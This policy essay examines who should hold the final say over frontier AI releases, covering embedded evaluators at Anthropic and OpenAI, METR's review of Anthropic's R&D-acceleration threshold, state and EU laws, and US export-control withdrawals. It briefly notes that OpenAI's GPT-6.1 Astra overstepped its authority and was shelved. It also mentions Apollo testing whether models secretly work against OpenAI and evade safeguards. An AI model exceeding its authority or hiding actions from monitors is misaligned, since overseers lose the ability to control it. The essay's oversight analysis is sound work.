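Fear of dismissal can make a channel useless. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

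A report that someone has bypassed the gate can also arrive too late to stop a launch. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, but its policy doesn't require a release to wait for the result. Such a report should pause the launch until someone outside the product team has checked it. The check might take a day.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access close to that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot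 access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

METR can't stop a release, but it can publish what it finds, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Companies had more control under earlier agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), Anthropic could have vetoed their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.

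METR's new terms are also better than those of Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that METR is far less independent than a bank examiner because its access depends on company policy.

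Six people also can't read everything. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects a team this small to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. If METR's staff don't mention a problem, it may be because they haven't reached it.

#### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi's account shows how much their tasks differ.

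| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with rules on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed, and a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
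| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. According to ITPro, the agreements also support OpenAI's commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

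If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a release and the chief executive overruled it, the evaluators might never find out, because none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. An employee could try to tell Apollo, but Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, unless OpenAI had already approved that employee as a contact.

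Apollo can't publish what it hears, even from an approved contact, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule helps keep rumours out of the reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

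Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 comes closest to checking a certification gate. It should cover how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions.

### METR checks Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company crosses that threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, a normal year makes training nine times as effective, counting both computing power and better methods, so two years of progress in one would make it 81 times as effective.

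In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

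METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would turn a ninefold yearly increase into a 76-fold one, while a speed-up of two, the threshold, would make it 81-fold. "Less than two" was accurate for this indicator but understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

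In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. The review showed that the public report sounded more confident than the private one, which nobody could have discovered without reading both. It did not uncover a release that should have failed.

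Crossing the threshold can make outside review compulsory. If Anthropic had crossed it and had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would have to delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and its finding that it hadn't meant that it didn't need an outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not done so when thezvi discussed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR got access because Anthropic chose to invite it.

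#### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR published a second report on the same day. After 11 weeks of work, it estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In the policy's example, that range would mean a yearly improvement of 17-fold to 729-fold, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had passed the doubling threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had passed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

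Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

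Keeping its methods from competitors is a reasonable argument for Anthropic not to publish the evidence, but not for withholding it from a regulator. If a government office could read the full version in confidence, Anthropic could protect its methods without asking everyone to rely on METR's judgement.

On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

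METR's review came 113 days after the July date of the models it covered, too late to affect any decision to release them. Outside review can still improve later documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public report afterwards. To help a fail decision hold, the same exchange would have to happen before the release.

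### What the laws require of a release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the release decision with the company. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. The law also protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, but it doesn't protect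 every engineer who might notice one.

A developer can defeat this approach by promising little, because the law mainly holds developers to their own frameworks. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. A company facing a delay that would cost $50 million would save money by breaking its framework and paying the fine, unless it feared a larger lawsuit under other laws, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

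New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill to ban the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced the ban with duties close to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own fail decision, but possibly not until many months after the release.

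Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set beforehand. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and, in most cases, arrange independent evaluations. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every provider of such models.

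| | What it requires of a release | Does an official have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow the published framework and report on the model's risks | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties from January 2027, with annual audits from 2028 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Go ahead only if the developer judges the risks acceptable | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |

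The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, far more than the $50 million cost of the delay.

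The EU can therefore enforce a fail decision, but only in its own market and probably only after building a case, which could be too late to prevent a disaster.

### The US government holds back three models

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

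OpenAI's next launch was more cautious. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 26, 2026), the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It planned a general release in the following weeks.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose two products by order has good reason to agree when the government asks it to limit a launch, so the request works much like a licence condition.

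Defenders of the official description can point out that no company has to apply for permission. The government intervened after Anthropic had released its models, which is closer to a product recall. OpenAI limited its launch after a request, but another company might have refused.

Lawfare's description fits the pressure on companies better than it fits the formal rules. The arrangement also lacks much of what makes a licence fair and predictable, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and written reasons that a company can challenge. In early November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. The government doesn't appear to have published the standard that Anthropic's models failed in June or met by July.

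The export-control action showed that a government can make a fail decision hold against a company's wishes, at least for 19 days. Without public reasons, though, outsiders can't tell whether the two models were too dangerous to release or the government made a mistake.

### Who should have the final say?

Company executives, independent evaluators and governments have different weaknesses as approvers.

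| | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Can draw on the people who built the system | Weak, because the company earns money from the launch | Minutes to days | To the board and shareholders, and to courts after harm |
| Independent evaluators | High, if the company gives them enough access | Better, but companies choose them | Usually weeks | Mainly their reputation |
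| Government | Varies widely | No direct share of the revenue, but an interest in growth | Up to 30 days of access under the US framework | To courts and voters, if it gives its reasons |

The argument for letting companies approve their own models is that they know the models best. OpenAI's staff found that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority, and the company shelved the model without being ordered to. An outside approver might have needed weeks to find the same fault, or missed it. But the people who know a model best can give evidence without making the final decision. Anthropic's August report also shows that a company can have a good estimate and still give the public a more reassuring version.

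Independent evaluators can report bad results without losing sales. They can also compare companies, as METR might after working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, a private evaluator with a veto would have great power over products that millions of people use, and the public would have no way to remove that evaluator.

Evaluators and companies also hire from the same small pool of experts. One member of the *Trust but Verify* writing group has since joined Anthropic, another works at Transluce, and an adviser to the paper has joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it, though such moves don't prove bias. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers, much as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

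Only a government can make every company in its market wait, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage of a delay. A government also has legal authority to stop a launch, and courts can review its decisions.

Many governments aren't ready for this job. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that at most seven had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. A government could also block a model for political reasons, or approve one because it wants the investment.

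Companies may try to limit a regulator's power to block a system even when they support that power in principle. Amodei has called for regulators to be able to block dangerous models. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that a bill drafted by Anthropic would override much state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a system. Amodei defended the company's record, citing its support for SB 53 and its delay of Mythos.

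A fail decision can hold without one approver having all the power. For models that could cause a catastrophe, it would be sensible to let either the company or a regulator impose a fail that the other could not overturn. Independent evaluators would send their full findings to the regulator before release and publish a redacted version. The regulator would apply published criteria by a fixed deadline and give written reasons that the company could challenge in court.

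The deadline matters because models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a 30-day review would have taken 40% of the interval. Evaluators could save some of that time by starting on earlier versions during training, as long as they also tested the final one.

If the regulator missed its deadline, a low-risk system could go ahead, but a model that could cause a catastrophe should stay on hold. Otherwise a company could get a dangerous model through by sending the regulator more documents than it could review in time. The same rule would have to cover powerful models that companies use only internally.
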